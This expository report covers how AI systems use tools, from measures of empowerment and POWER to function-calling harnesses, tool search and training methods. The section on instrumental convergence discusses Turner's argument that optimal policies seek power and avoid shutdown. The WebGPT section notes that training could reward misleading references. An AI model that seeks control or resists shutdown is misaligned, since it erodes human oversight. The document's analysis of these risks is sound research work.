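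Feedback can recover some of this loss. If the system can check the switch and try once more when the first call fails, it fails overall only 4% of the time, and its empowerment rises to about 0.88 bits. A second call without checking would often undo the first. Reliability can therefore depend on whether the system can see what a tool has done, as well as on the tool itself.

### When other agents act too

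Another agent can reduce a tool's value without touching the tool. Suppose a rival acts on the single switch after the system's last call. If the rival always flips the switch, the system still has one bit of empowerment, because it can allow for the flip. If the rival flips it at random half the time, or always turns it off, the system's empowerment is zero, because nothing the system does changes the odds of either final position.

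Simulations show similar effects. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour is hard to predict. Simulated agents that acted only to maximize their empowerment therefore kept out of each other's way without being told to avoid collisions.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat other agents' actions as interference in the link between an agent's actions and its future. They simulated pairs of agents joined by a tendon, each trying to maximize its own empowerment. The agents cooperated when they had similar strength, but when one was stronger, it came to dominate the other.

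A tool that makes one agent stronger may therefore also change how others behave toward that agent. The others may end up better or worse off. Salge and colleagues describe some shared environments where one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's, and some where agents that each pursue their own empowerment all end up with a lot of it. These are simple simulated worlds, so they show that such effects are possible but not how common they are among animals, people or AI systems.

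### A measure based on goals

Empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone would want them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper uses Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical worlds that are in one state at a time. The agent's actions determine the probability of each possible next state. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a score.

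Their measure, POWER, is roughly the score that an agent could expect to achieve on a goal chosen at random. To calculate it, one works out how well the agent could do on a given reward function if it acted perfectly, with later rewards counting for less. The calculation leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect, and rescales the result. It then averages over many possible reward functions.

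The ten switches show how this differs from empowerment. Suppose each arrangement has a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the final arrangement matters. If the system can reach m arrangements, the best of them has an average value of m/(m+1), because m random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into m+1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest point lies one gap below 1.

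| Calls | Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Average value of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 3.46 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 176 | 7.46 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

Going from three calls to ten adds more than 2.5 bits of empowerment but raises the average best value by less than 0.005. Empowerment keeps growing because each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit, even if the new outcomes are no better than the old ones. The average best value levels off because it can't exceed 1, and with 176 outcomes to choose from, one is usually almost perfect.

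The levelling off depends on values having an upper limit and on many outcomes coming close to it. If a single arrangement were worth a million times more than any other, the system would gain a lot from a tool that could reach it, and the number of other arrangements the tool could reach would matter much less.

Both calculations give the same result for a switch that controls a lamp and one that controls a dam's sluice, even though opening the sluice may flood a valley. Each switch has two positions, so each gives the system one bit of empowerment. If the value of each position is random between 0 and 1, each switch also gives an average best value of 0.667. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, could reflect the difference if someone chose reward functions that gave more weight to floods than to lamps. That judgement would have to come from outside the measure, and the choice of reward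 functions can change POWER a great deal.

### Which outcomes serve a goal?

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study how empowerment relates to the ability to achieve particular goals. They consider a robot that helps a person without knowing which of several goals the person has. They connect empowerment to this ability through goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens.

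If the possible goals exclude one another and the person usually achieves the one they pursue, an observer can usually guess the goal from the result. A high success rate therefore guarantees some goal revelation. Goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, because the person's goal affects the world only through their actions. So a person who can achieve their goals must have some empowerment, though they can have empowerment without being able to achieve any goal.

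Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a choice between two interfaces. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The first interface is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second interface lets the person achieve any of the four goals with certainty, but it has only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would give them the board of switches, because it has more possible histories.

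This calculation counts whole histories, whereas the ten-switch example counted only final arrangements. The board's 512 histories lead to just 64 final arrangements, so counting those instead would give 6 bits. Even then, the board has far more empowerment than there are goals to use it on.

Goal revelation is also flawed, because it can stay high even when a person can't achieve their goals. Suppose an interface lets a person achieve either of two goals 90% of the time. If someone secretly swaps the controls, the person gets the wrong result 90% of the time and never the right one. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out from the wrong result what the person wanted, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits.

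The researchers also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state best 58% of the time. Goal revelation and the minimum guaranteed by the person's success rate did so 42% of the time. All three measures tended to rise and fall together, but agreement was easier in these environments than it might be elsewhere because every outcome was a possible goal.

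Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted the paper and derived its mathematics under the direction of one of the authors, and all the authors take full responsibility for it. Readers can check the counts in the interface example by hand, so they don't need to trust those derivations. The example is a strong reason not to assume that a tool with more possible outputs is more useful.

### Efficacy in AI agents

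Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, include the environment directly in their measure of an agent's influence, which they call efficacy. It combines how much control an agent has within its environment with how consequential that environment is. They distinguish simulated environments, physical environments, and mediated ones, where the agent affects the world through people. Combining the two judgements gives a level from E.0 to E.5:

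| Environment | No control (observes only) | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

AlphaGo is at E.1, because even mastery of Go affects only the game. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools is at E.2, because it can influence what people think and do but can't act online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is at E.3, and a Waymo self-driving car is at E.4. Comparing the two language models doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the models also differ. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that the same model may have a very different profile depending on its environment and tools.

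They suggest empowerment as one way to measure control on a scale from 0 to 1, where values below 0.33 would count as constrained, values from 0.33 up to 0.67 as intermediate, and higher values as comprehensive. Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment in bits, so converting it to this scale requires dividing by a maximum, and the choice of maximum can change the result. With ten switches, one call gives 3.46 of a possible 10 bits, or about 0.35, which counts as intermediate. If those switches belong to a building with 1,000, the same call gives about 0.003 of the possible total, which counts as constrained.

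The three kinds of environment also fit some software poorly. An assistant that deletes a company's records isn't in a simulation, isn't moving physical objects and may not need a person to carry out its decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say Claude acts mainly in a mediated environment, with some capacity to act more directly through computer operations. They present the levels as initial guidance that needs refinement, which seems right. Still, the table, unlike a measure in bits, reflects that a little control over something important may matter more than complete control over a game.

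Measuring the empowerment of a real language-model system is also hard, because nobody can list all the web pages it might see after ten clicks. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes estimating it from records of a system's actions and the text it received afterwards. The method represents both as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then tests how well a trained program can match actions to the results that followed. If the matches are easy to find, the actions carried a lot of information about the results. The paper presents this estimate as a complement to ordinary tests, which measure success at tasks that people have chosen.

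### Do trained agents discover tools?

An agent can benefit from a tool only if it learns what the tool can do. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tested whether agents would discover uses for objects without being taught. They trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward.

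The agents went through six phases of strategy. They learned to build shelters from movable boxes, which led them to discover that ramps could get them over obstacles. Each new strategy pressured the other team to adapt. Moving a ramp into place and climbing it would fit the standard definition of animal tool use, which includes using an object to change the user's own position.

This is good evidence that agents can discover tools that help with a simple objective. It also shows how an opponent's response can reduce a tool's value, since a shelter gives less protection once the seekers can use a ramp. But the agents didn't invent the boxes or ramps, because the researchers had already put them in the environment. The result also doesn't show that the agents wanted tools for their own sake, since the objects helped them win the only game they played.

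Agents can also build useful structures when their objective is greater control. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put agents in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft and had them act to increase their empowerment, a measure of their control over the world. The agents dealt with hazards and rearranged the world so that they could reach more of it, and agents with different physical abilities produced different structures. These agents were designed to seek more options, whereas the hide-and-seek agents found uses for objects while trying to win.

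### Do most goals favour acquiring means?

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued for a stronger claim, that capable agents would tend to seek resources and other means of control, whatever they ultimately wanted, because these help with a wide range of goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, imagined an extreme example in which a machine turns the whole planet into computers in order to prove a mathematical conjecture. The machine would do this because more computers would help with the proof, even if it had no desire for power.

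Critics object that this attributes human ambitions to machines. People may seek power because evolution gave them a drive for it, and a program has no such history. Turner and colleagues answer with a mathematical proof about policies, which are rules that specify what an agent does in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward.

In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two paths. The right path offers a copy of every option on the left, plus extra options. If a reward function makes the left path better, swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right produces a reward function that makes the right path better. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the right path, and its extra options increase its advantage. The same reasoning applies in many environments where someone can shut the agent down,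 because being shut down usually leaves it with fewer options. For most reward functions in these environments, an optimal policy keeps options open, and this doesn't require a human-like drive.

The proof shows that instrumental convergence doesn't have to rely on human psychology. A harder objection is that real systems don't have goals chosen at random. If someone set a goal for the ten switches by giving each arrangement a random value, the current arrangement would be the best only one time in 1,024, so almost every goal would favour using the tool. But a person who enters a room usually wants most of the switches left alone. Developers also choose what they train systems to do, and a system trained to leave things as they are may have little reason to seek more control.

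The claim is weaker still when each tool call carries a penalty. Three calls already give the system an average best value of 0.994, so seven more would be worth making only if their penalties totaled less than 0.005. Similarly, an assistant that has to move one meeting gains little from controlling the whole company's calendars. Minsky's machine is different because more computers might keep improving its chances for a very long time. Instrumental convergence is therefore most plausible for systems that plan well over long periods and have goals they can keep advancing with more resources.

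Trained systems also don't follow optimal policies, so they may miss a useful tool or keep using one that no longer helps. Turner and colleagues expect later work to extend their theory to learned policies, and make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

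## How does a language model call a tool?

Suppose a user writes to an office assistant, "Move my meeting with Ana to Thursday and tell her." The assistant's harness offers its language model three tools: `list_events`, `move_event` and `send_email`. The model writes requests to use these tools, and the harness carries them out. Developers call this function calling or tool calling.

### One request from start to finish

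The harness first sends the model the user's message, today's date (Monday 12 October 2026) and a description of each tool. The descriptions are usually in JSON, a text format that stores data in labelled fields. The one for moving an event might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Move one calendar event to a new start time. Keeps its length. Does not notify the guests.",
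  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string", "description": "The id given by list_events"},
      "new_start": {"type": "string", "description": "For example 2026-10-12T09:00"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "new_start"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The part under "parameters" is a schema, which specifies the inputs a tool takes and the form they must have. This tool needs two pieces of text and accepts nothing else.

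The model doesn't yet know which meeting the user means, so it writes a call to `list_events` for the current week. The harness runs the call and returns the result as text. It shows a budget review with Ana on Tuesday at 14:00, her email address, and a client call on Thursday from 14:00 to 15:00. The user is therefore busy at the usual hour on Thursday. The model could ask which time the user would prefer, but here it picks 15:00. The harness receives this call:

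```json
{
  "id": "call_2",
  "name": "move_event",
  "input": {"event_id": "ev_31", "new_start": "2026-10-15T15:00"}
}
```

Before running it, the harness checks that the tool exists, that the inputs fit the schema, that `ev_31` is a real event and that this user may change it. Ordinary code then contacts the calendar service, and the harness returns a short result:

```json
{"id": "call_2", "result": "Moved to Thursday 15 October, 15:00 to 15:30"}
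```

The model now has the new time and Ana's address, so it writes a call to `send_email` with a short message for her. The harness sends the email and reports that it went out. The model then writes that the meeting is on Thursday at 15:00 and that Ana knows. This response contains no call, so the harness stops and shows it to the user. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop, in which the program keeps running tools and returning results as long as the model's responses contain calls.

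This request took four passes through the model, one for each of the three calls and one for the final answer. The model keeps no information from earlier passes, so it has to process the whole exchange each time. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists what the model needs after a call: the tool definitions, the original prompt, the call and the tool's output.

### The model writes and the harness acts

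If a model writes "I've moved your meeting" without calling the calendar tool, the meeting stays where it was. A faulty harness could also return "Moved" without contacting the calendar, and the model would have no direct way to notice, because it receives only the tool's description and result, not its code.

The harness therefore controls permissions. It holds the calendar password, so the model never needs to read it. A developer can instruct the model not to email anyone outside the company, but this only makes such an email less likely. If the harness rejects outside addresses, the email won't go out, whatever the model writes. The harness can also prompt the user to approve an email before sending it.

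Developers can limit a tool further by giving the model fewer inputs to fill in. OpenAI advises that if a program already has the number of the order a customer wants refunded, its refund tool shouldn't require the model to supply it. This is meant to make calls more accurate, but it also prevents the model from refunding the wrong order. An email tool could likewise take only the text of the message, and the harness would always send it to the event's guests.

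Parts of the harness may belong to different companies. Developers run most tools in their own programs, but Anthropic runs its web search and code execution tools on its own servers. The model may search several times before the developer's program receives anything. The developer can choose whether to offer these tools but normally doesn't handle each call.

### How does the call stay well-formed?

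A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the harness has to find the call among them. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes a format in which a call was ordinary text between tags. Developers had to tell the service to stop generating at the closing tag, because the model could otherwise have carried on and made up the tool's result.

Many newer models use special tokens that mark the parts of a response and don't occur in ordinary text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use them to separate output into channels. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes one channel for reasoning, one for function calls and one for the final answer. Another special token marks the end of a call, so generation can stop while the harness runs the tool.

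These markers show where a call begins and ends, but its contents may still be malformed. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking system needs the number of passengers as an integer, but the model might write the word "two" instead. Schema-restricted decoding prevents this. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program normally picks the next token according to those probabilities. With the restriction, the program first works out which tokens could continue a valid call, and excludes the rest:

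p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u) if token t is allowed, and 0 otherwise, where the sum is over all allowed tokens u

Suppose the model has reached the number of passengers and gives a probability of 60% to a quotation mark, 30% to the digit 2 and 10% to the digit 3. The quotation mark would begin text, not a number, so the program excludes it. The probabilities of the two digits then rise to 75% and 25%.

Strict mode guarantees the form of a call but not its content. The model may still give the number of travellers as 3 when there are two, or give a valid date for the wrong Thursday. Anthropic says developers no longer need to validate calls in strict mode, but that can only apply to their form. A harness still has to check that an event exists and that the user is allowed to move it.

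A well-designed schema can also rule out some mistakes in a call's content. Anthropic's example of a flight search accepts only whole numbers of passengers from 1 to 10. OpenAI warns against giving a light-switch tool separate "on" and "off" inputs, because a call could set both to true.

### How does the model choose a tool?

The harness puts the tool descriptions into the text the model reads, and the model chooses a tool much as it chooses any other words. Small details in a description can therefore change what the model does. According to its description, `move_event` doesn't notify guests, so the model has to email Ana. If the calendar did notify guests but the description left this out, Ana would probably get two messages.

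OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information that the model has. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem* reports that the quality of descriptions affected the choice of tool more than anything else, including the tools' names, in over 20,000 evaluations by the tool-building company Arcade.dev. Rewriting only the descriptions cut errors to about a tenth. These are a vendor's own figures, but Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) provides similar evidence. In Anthropic's test, adding sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%.

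Sam Partee, Arcade's head of engineering, also recommends building tools around whole tasks. A single tool could move a meeting and tell the guests, so the model would have fewer steps to get right. According to Partee, several benchmarks show that chains of six or more calls fail over half the time. The article doesn't name the benchmarks, so the claim is hard to check. A combined tool is also less flexible, because the user can no longer move a meeting without telling the guests.

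The developer can also restrict whether the model calls a tool and which one. OpenAI lets developers require at least one call, force a call to a particular tool, limit the model to a subset of its tools, or forbid calls.

### Parallel calls and failed calls

A model can write several calls in one response, and OpenAI's models have been able to do this since November 2023. OpenAI's *Assistants Function Calling* describes a weather assistant that requests the temperature and the chance of rain together. Each call has its own id, so the harness can match results to calls even if the calls finish out of order. Users of gpt-oss on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, pointed out that the model never writes the second call if generation stops at the end of the first.

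Calls that don't depend on each other, such as reading this week's events and next week's, can run in parallel to save time. Moving the meeting and emailing Ana in parallel would be risky, because the email could give Ana a new time even if the move failed.

When a call fails, the harness normally returns the error as text. If someone else has just booked the user for Thursday at 15:00, the result might be "Error: 15:00 is no longer free", and the model can try another time or ask the user. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a weather request with no location. The harness returns a message naming the missing input, and Claude tries again with a location included. Claude will correct an invalid call two or three times before apologizing to the user.

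Some failures leave it unclear whether a tool call worked. If the connection drops just after the harness sends the email, the harness may not receive confirmation that Ana got it. Retrying could send her a second copy, but without a retry she might never get the message. This uncertainty matters much less for tools that only read, such as `list_events`, because repeating the call is harmless.

### Reasoning between calls

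In the meeting example, the model had to work out that the user was busy at 14:00 on Thursday before it could choose another time. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed having models write down such reasoning between actions. Earlier methods had used models for either reasoning or acting, and the title combines the two words.

ReAct expands the model's action space from A, the set of actions available in the environment, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. A text from L, called a thought, has no effect outside the model, but it becomes part of the model's input for the next step. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) divides each step into a thought, an action and an observation. In the meeting example, the thought might be that 15:00 is the first free time after the client call, the action is the call to `move_event`, and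 the observation is the calendar's confirmation.

Yao and colleagues got models to do this mainly by prompting them with a few human-written worked examples of thoughts and actions, which the models continued in the same style. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) challenges their explanation of why this worked. In tasks such as AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the benefit came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather than from alternating thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could affect performance.

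This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it applies less to current systems. Developers now train models to reason and call tools, so the models depend less on examples in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, the gpt-oss models can call tools partway through their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The harness has to send this reasoning back with the tool's result so that the model can continue from it.

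OpenAI recommends removing the model's reasoning from later requests once the model has given its final answer, though the function calls can stay. If the user then asks why the meeting is at 15:00, the model can read that it moved the meeting but not why it chose that time, so it has to work out a likely reason from the calendar.

### Running code and operating a screen

To use a tool that runs code, the model writes a program as the tool's input. The harness runs the program and returns the printed output or error message to the model. In one example, OpenAI describes such a tool to the model with the words "Executes arbitrary Python code." If the user asks how many hours of meetings they had last year, the model can write a few lines of code to add them up.

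Where the code runs determines what it can affect. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* runs it in a sandboxed container, a closed-off environment on a server, where the model can analyse data and create or edit files. Anthropic also defines a tool for shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system, but the developer's own program runs those commands. A command to delete a folder might remove only temporary files in a container but could remove a company's records on an office computer.

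Computer use lets a model operate software through the same screen a person would use. Many current models can read images as well as text, so the harness sends a screenshot. The model writes an action, such as clicking a certain point, typing words or pressing a key. The harness performs the action and sends a new screenshot. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* lists versions of Claude's computer tool going back to October 2024.

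To move Ana's meeting this way, the model might click on the event, open the date field, type the new date, change the time and press "Save". That takes at least five actions instead of one call to `move_event`, and a pop-up or a misplaced click could interrupt them. But this method works with any program that has a usable screen, even if nobody has written a tool for that program. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends the method for tasks that a person could do through the interface, such as filling in forms. It also advises running it in an isolated browser or virtual machine and having a person oversee high-impact actions.

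Tools that run code or control a browser make the harness's checks harder. A call to `move_event` names the event and the new time, so the harness can easily compare them with the user's permissions. But a click 400 pixels across and 300 down could land on "Save" or "Delete", depending on what is on the screen. And to judge a program before running it, the harness would have to predict what the program will do. It's often more practical to limit what the code or the browser can access.

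### The cost of a large catalogue

Tool descriptions take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. If a company connects its assistant to 500 tools with 200-token descriptions, the descriptions fill 100,000 tokens before any work starts. The meeting request needed four passes through the model, so the model would process 400,000 tokens of descriptions to make three short calls. Providers can store the processed descriptions and reuse them, which lowers the cost but doesn't free any space.

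Two hundred tokens per tool is a low estimate. According to Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search*, 50 tools can take 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or 200 to 400 each. Anthropic also gives an example of five workplace services whose 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each. At that rate, 500 tools would take about 474,000 tokens.

A long list also makes it harder to choose the right tool, especially when names are similar, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that Claude chooses less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 tools. OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20, but not as a firm rule.

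### Searching for tools on demand

One remedy is to give the model a tool for finding other tools. In Anthropic's version, the developer still submits every definition, but the model at first receives only the search tool and a few often-used tools. For the meeting request, it might search for "calendar". The service looks for matches in the catalogue's names and descriptions and adds the matching definitions to the conversation, up to five by default. The model can then call those tools as usual, but it would need a second search if the email tool wasn't among them.

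The search tool takes about 500 tokens, according to Anthropic. With five tools of 200 tokens each, the total is about 1,500 tokens instead of 100,000. In Anthropic's internal tests with large catalogues, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for its Opus 4 model and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Opus 4.5. The later model gained less, perhaps because it was already better at choosing from a long list. *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's test on 250 tasks, tool search used 47% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

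Searching adds a step, and it can fail if the model's search terms don't match the words in the catalogue. OpenAI's *Tool search* reduces this risk by grouping related tools and showing the model each group's name and description from the start. Loading every tool is simpler when the set is small, and Anthropic's *Tool search* says it is typically faster with fewer than about ten tools.

Tool search reduces how much the model has to read, but it doesn't limit what the system can do. Anthropic allows up to 10,000 searchable tools per request, and the model can load any of them if it searches for the right words. A developer who doesn't want the assistant to issue refunds should remove the refund tool from the catalogue, because the model can still find and load a tool that starts out unloaded.

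### Calling many tools from code

Tool results can also fill the context window. Anthropic gives the example of a manager who asks which of 20 team members exceeded their travel budgets. Each person has 50 to 100 expense items, so ordinary function calling would put 1,000 to 2,000 items into the conversation, and the model would have to add them up by reading them.

Programmatic tool calling lets the model write one program that makes all these calls. In Anthropic's version, described in *Programmatic tool calling*, the program runs in a container and pauses at each tool call. The developer's harness runs the call and returns the result to the program, which then continues. The model receives only what the program prints at the end, in this case the names of the people who overspent and the amounts. According to Vaughan's *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026), OpenAI's version works similarly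 but uses JavaScript.

The savings depend on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic found that this method used about 38% fewer input tokens without changing accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark where the model made only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same but costs rose by about 8%. Writing and running a program isn't worth the overhead if the model has to read each result before it can decide what to do next.

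The harness can still refuse any individual call, but the model no longer reads the results between calls. If a program selects the wrong events, it could move 50 meetings before the model receives any sign of a mistake. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* therefore recommends that, by default, models use direct calls for changes and other actions that may need approval. Under this advice, a program could search a year of events for meetings with Ana, but the model would still call `move_event` and `send_email` directly.

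## How do language models learn to use tools?

A model trained only to continue internet text is unlikely to write tool calls in the form that a harness needs, so developers have to teach it to. At first they trained models to copy people using a tool. Later they had a model identify where calls would be useful in ordinary text, and then they began rewarding models for completing tasks. Developers now usually start with copying and then use rewards.

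### Copying people

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a short record of its progress. It then wrote one command, for example to search, click a link, scroll or quote a passage to use as a reference in its answer.

GPT-3 had not learned these commands, so people used the same browser to produce about 6,000 demonstrations. The researchers trained the model to predict the person's command at each step, a method called behaviour cloning. A model that only copies people is unlikely to become much better than they are, so the researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person judged which of two answers was better. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements so that it could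 score new answers.

The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to single answers from the cloned model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model helped less; people preferred the resulting answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time.

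Adding more demonstrations would have improved the model only slowly. Doubling their number raised its score by about 0.13 points. On this scale, people prefer an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time, and an answer with a 0.13-point lead about 53% of the time.

Copying also prepares a model poorly for questions unlike those in the demonstrations. Most of the demonstration questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When the researchers tried questions meant to draw false answers, the model sometimes relied on poor sources, and in one case it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Training on people's judgements adds another problem, because the judges relied on references that the model had chosen. The training could therefore reward the model for choosing convincing references even if they misrepresented the evidence.

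### Letting the model label its own text

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) taught the language model GPT-J to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. People wrote only a handful of examples for each tool, and the model produced the rest. GPT-J has 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network.

GPT-J went through ordinary web text and proposed calls at places where it thought one was likely. A program ran all of these calls. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the next words of the text easier to predict:

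L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

- L⁺ is the model's loss on the words after the call when it has seen both the call and its result. A lower loss means a better prediction.
- L⁻ is the smaller of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result.
- τ is the threshold, which was 0.5 for the calculator and the translator and 1.0 for the other tools.

Each loss comes from the same formula, where the sum runs from j = i to the end of the text:

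L(z) = −Σ w(j−i) · log p(x(j) | z, x(1), …, x(j−1))

- x(j) is the token at position j in the text, and i is the position of the call.
- z is what the model sees before the text, which is nothing, the call alone, or the call with its result.
- p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next.
- w is a weight that falls with distance from the call. The first five tokens have weights of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and later tokens have none.

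One web page compared the temperature of Venus, 735 K, with the 499 K it would have with an atmosphere like Earth's. Just before the page gave the ratio, GPT-J proposed the call `Calculator(735 / 499)`, which returned 1.47. The page continued with "1.47", and having the result lowered the loss by 1.59, well above the threshold. With natural logarithms, that multiplies the probability of the next few tokens by about 4.9 on average. The page then repeated "735 / 499" in brackets, which the model could copy from the call even without its result. The comparison with an unanswered call ensures that a call doesn't pass just because its wording contains such a hint.

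In another text, 85 patients made up 23% of a group, and GPT-J generated a call to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, was unrelated to the words that followed. The difference was −0.02, so the filter rejected the call.

The researchers inserted the surviving calls into the text and trained GPT-J on it. The trained model solved 40% of the problems in ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, compared with 15% when the researchers disabled its calls. GPT-3, which is about 26 times larger, solved 14% without tools. On general-knowledge questions, Wikipedia search helped GPT-J, but GPT-3 still did better.

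The method has several weaknesses:

- It finds few examples for some tools. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.
- It doesn't teach a model to use one tool's result as the input to another, because it generates each call separately.
- An easier prediction isn't always a sign of a useful call. A search for "Fast train success" returned an irrelevant passage about a pop single but scored 0.92, while a sensible request for today's date scored only 0.33.

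The trained model was also poor at judging when to call a tool. Under ordinary decoding, in which the model writes its most likely next token, it called a tool for only 8.5% of the questions in one set. The researchers then let it start a call whenever the token that opens a call was among its ten most likely. Accuracy rose from 19% to 26%, but the model called a tool for every question.

The filter also suits only tools that return information, because an action such as moving a meeting would rarely make the next words of a web page easier to predict. The method runs every candidate call before judging it, so a model with `send_email` would have sent emails even for the calls that the filter then rejected.

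### Rewarding results

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use several tools in a row, because the reward depends on the outcome of the whole attempt. *Agent-as-Tool* (2025) describes a simple version, in which a model with 7 billion parameters can make up to ten rounds of tool calls before it answers a question. A program then gives the answer −2 if its format is wrong, and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 based on how closely its words match a reference answer. For example, "Marie Curie" would get 0.8 if the reference were "Marie Skłodowska Curie".

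The model makes 12 attempts at each question, and training compares them with one another. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download, gives the rule for this comparison:

A = R − mean(R)

R is the reward for one attempt, mean(R) is the average reward over all attempts at the same question, and A is the attempt's advantage. Suppose three of the 12 attempts score 1 and the other nine score 0. The average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one has −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all 12 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The model therefore needs tasks that it solves on some attempts and fails on others.

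For this reason, developers usually begin by training the model to imitate examples, so that it succeeds at least occasionally. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) removed the parts of one training method in turn and found that performance fell most without this first stage. The examples now often come from other models. DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each of several fields, including coding and search, then trained the final model on the specialists' output before further reinforcement learning.

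### Why the tool's text doesn't count

Each attempt, or episode, contains both the model's own text and the text that the tools return. Developers separate the two by multiplying each token's contribution by a mask. Leaving out some averaging and the terms that keep each update small, training tries to increase

A × Σ m(t) · log p(t)

where p(t) is the probability that the model gives to token t, and the mask m(t) is 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 if a tool returned it. The model still reads the tool's text and can base its next step on it. But training doesn't make the model more or less likely to write that text itself.

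| Part of the episode | Who produced it | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Model | 1 |
| Tool call | Model | 1 |
| Tool result or retrieved passage | Tool | 0 |
| Final answer | Model | 1 |

This table is based on *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. Without the mask, a correct answer would also reinforce the text of the web pages the model had read, which might teach the model to write search results itself instead of calling the search tool.

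Experiments support using the mask. *Search-R1* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search engine, and with the mask, training was more stable and the results were consistently better. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports a larger effect in a 3-billion-parameter model that could search and run Python code. Without the mask, the model's reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper suggests that training may be less stable when the model receives output from several kinds of tool rather than one.

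### Making tasks and tools in bulk

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek used about 85,000 for its 2025 model. Most involved real tools, including over 50,000 search tasks and almost 25,000 coding tasks. For coding, DeepSeek collected bug reports from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and the changes that fixed the bugs. It kept a case only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass without making any passing test fail. The same tests could then check the model's fix.

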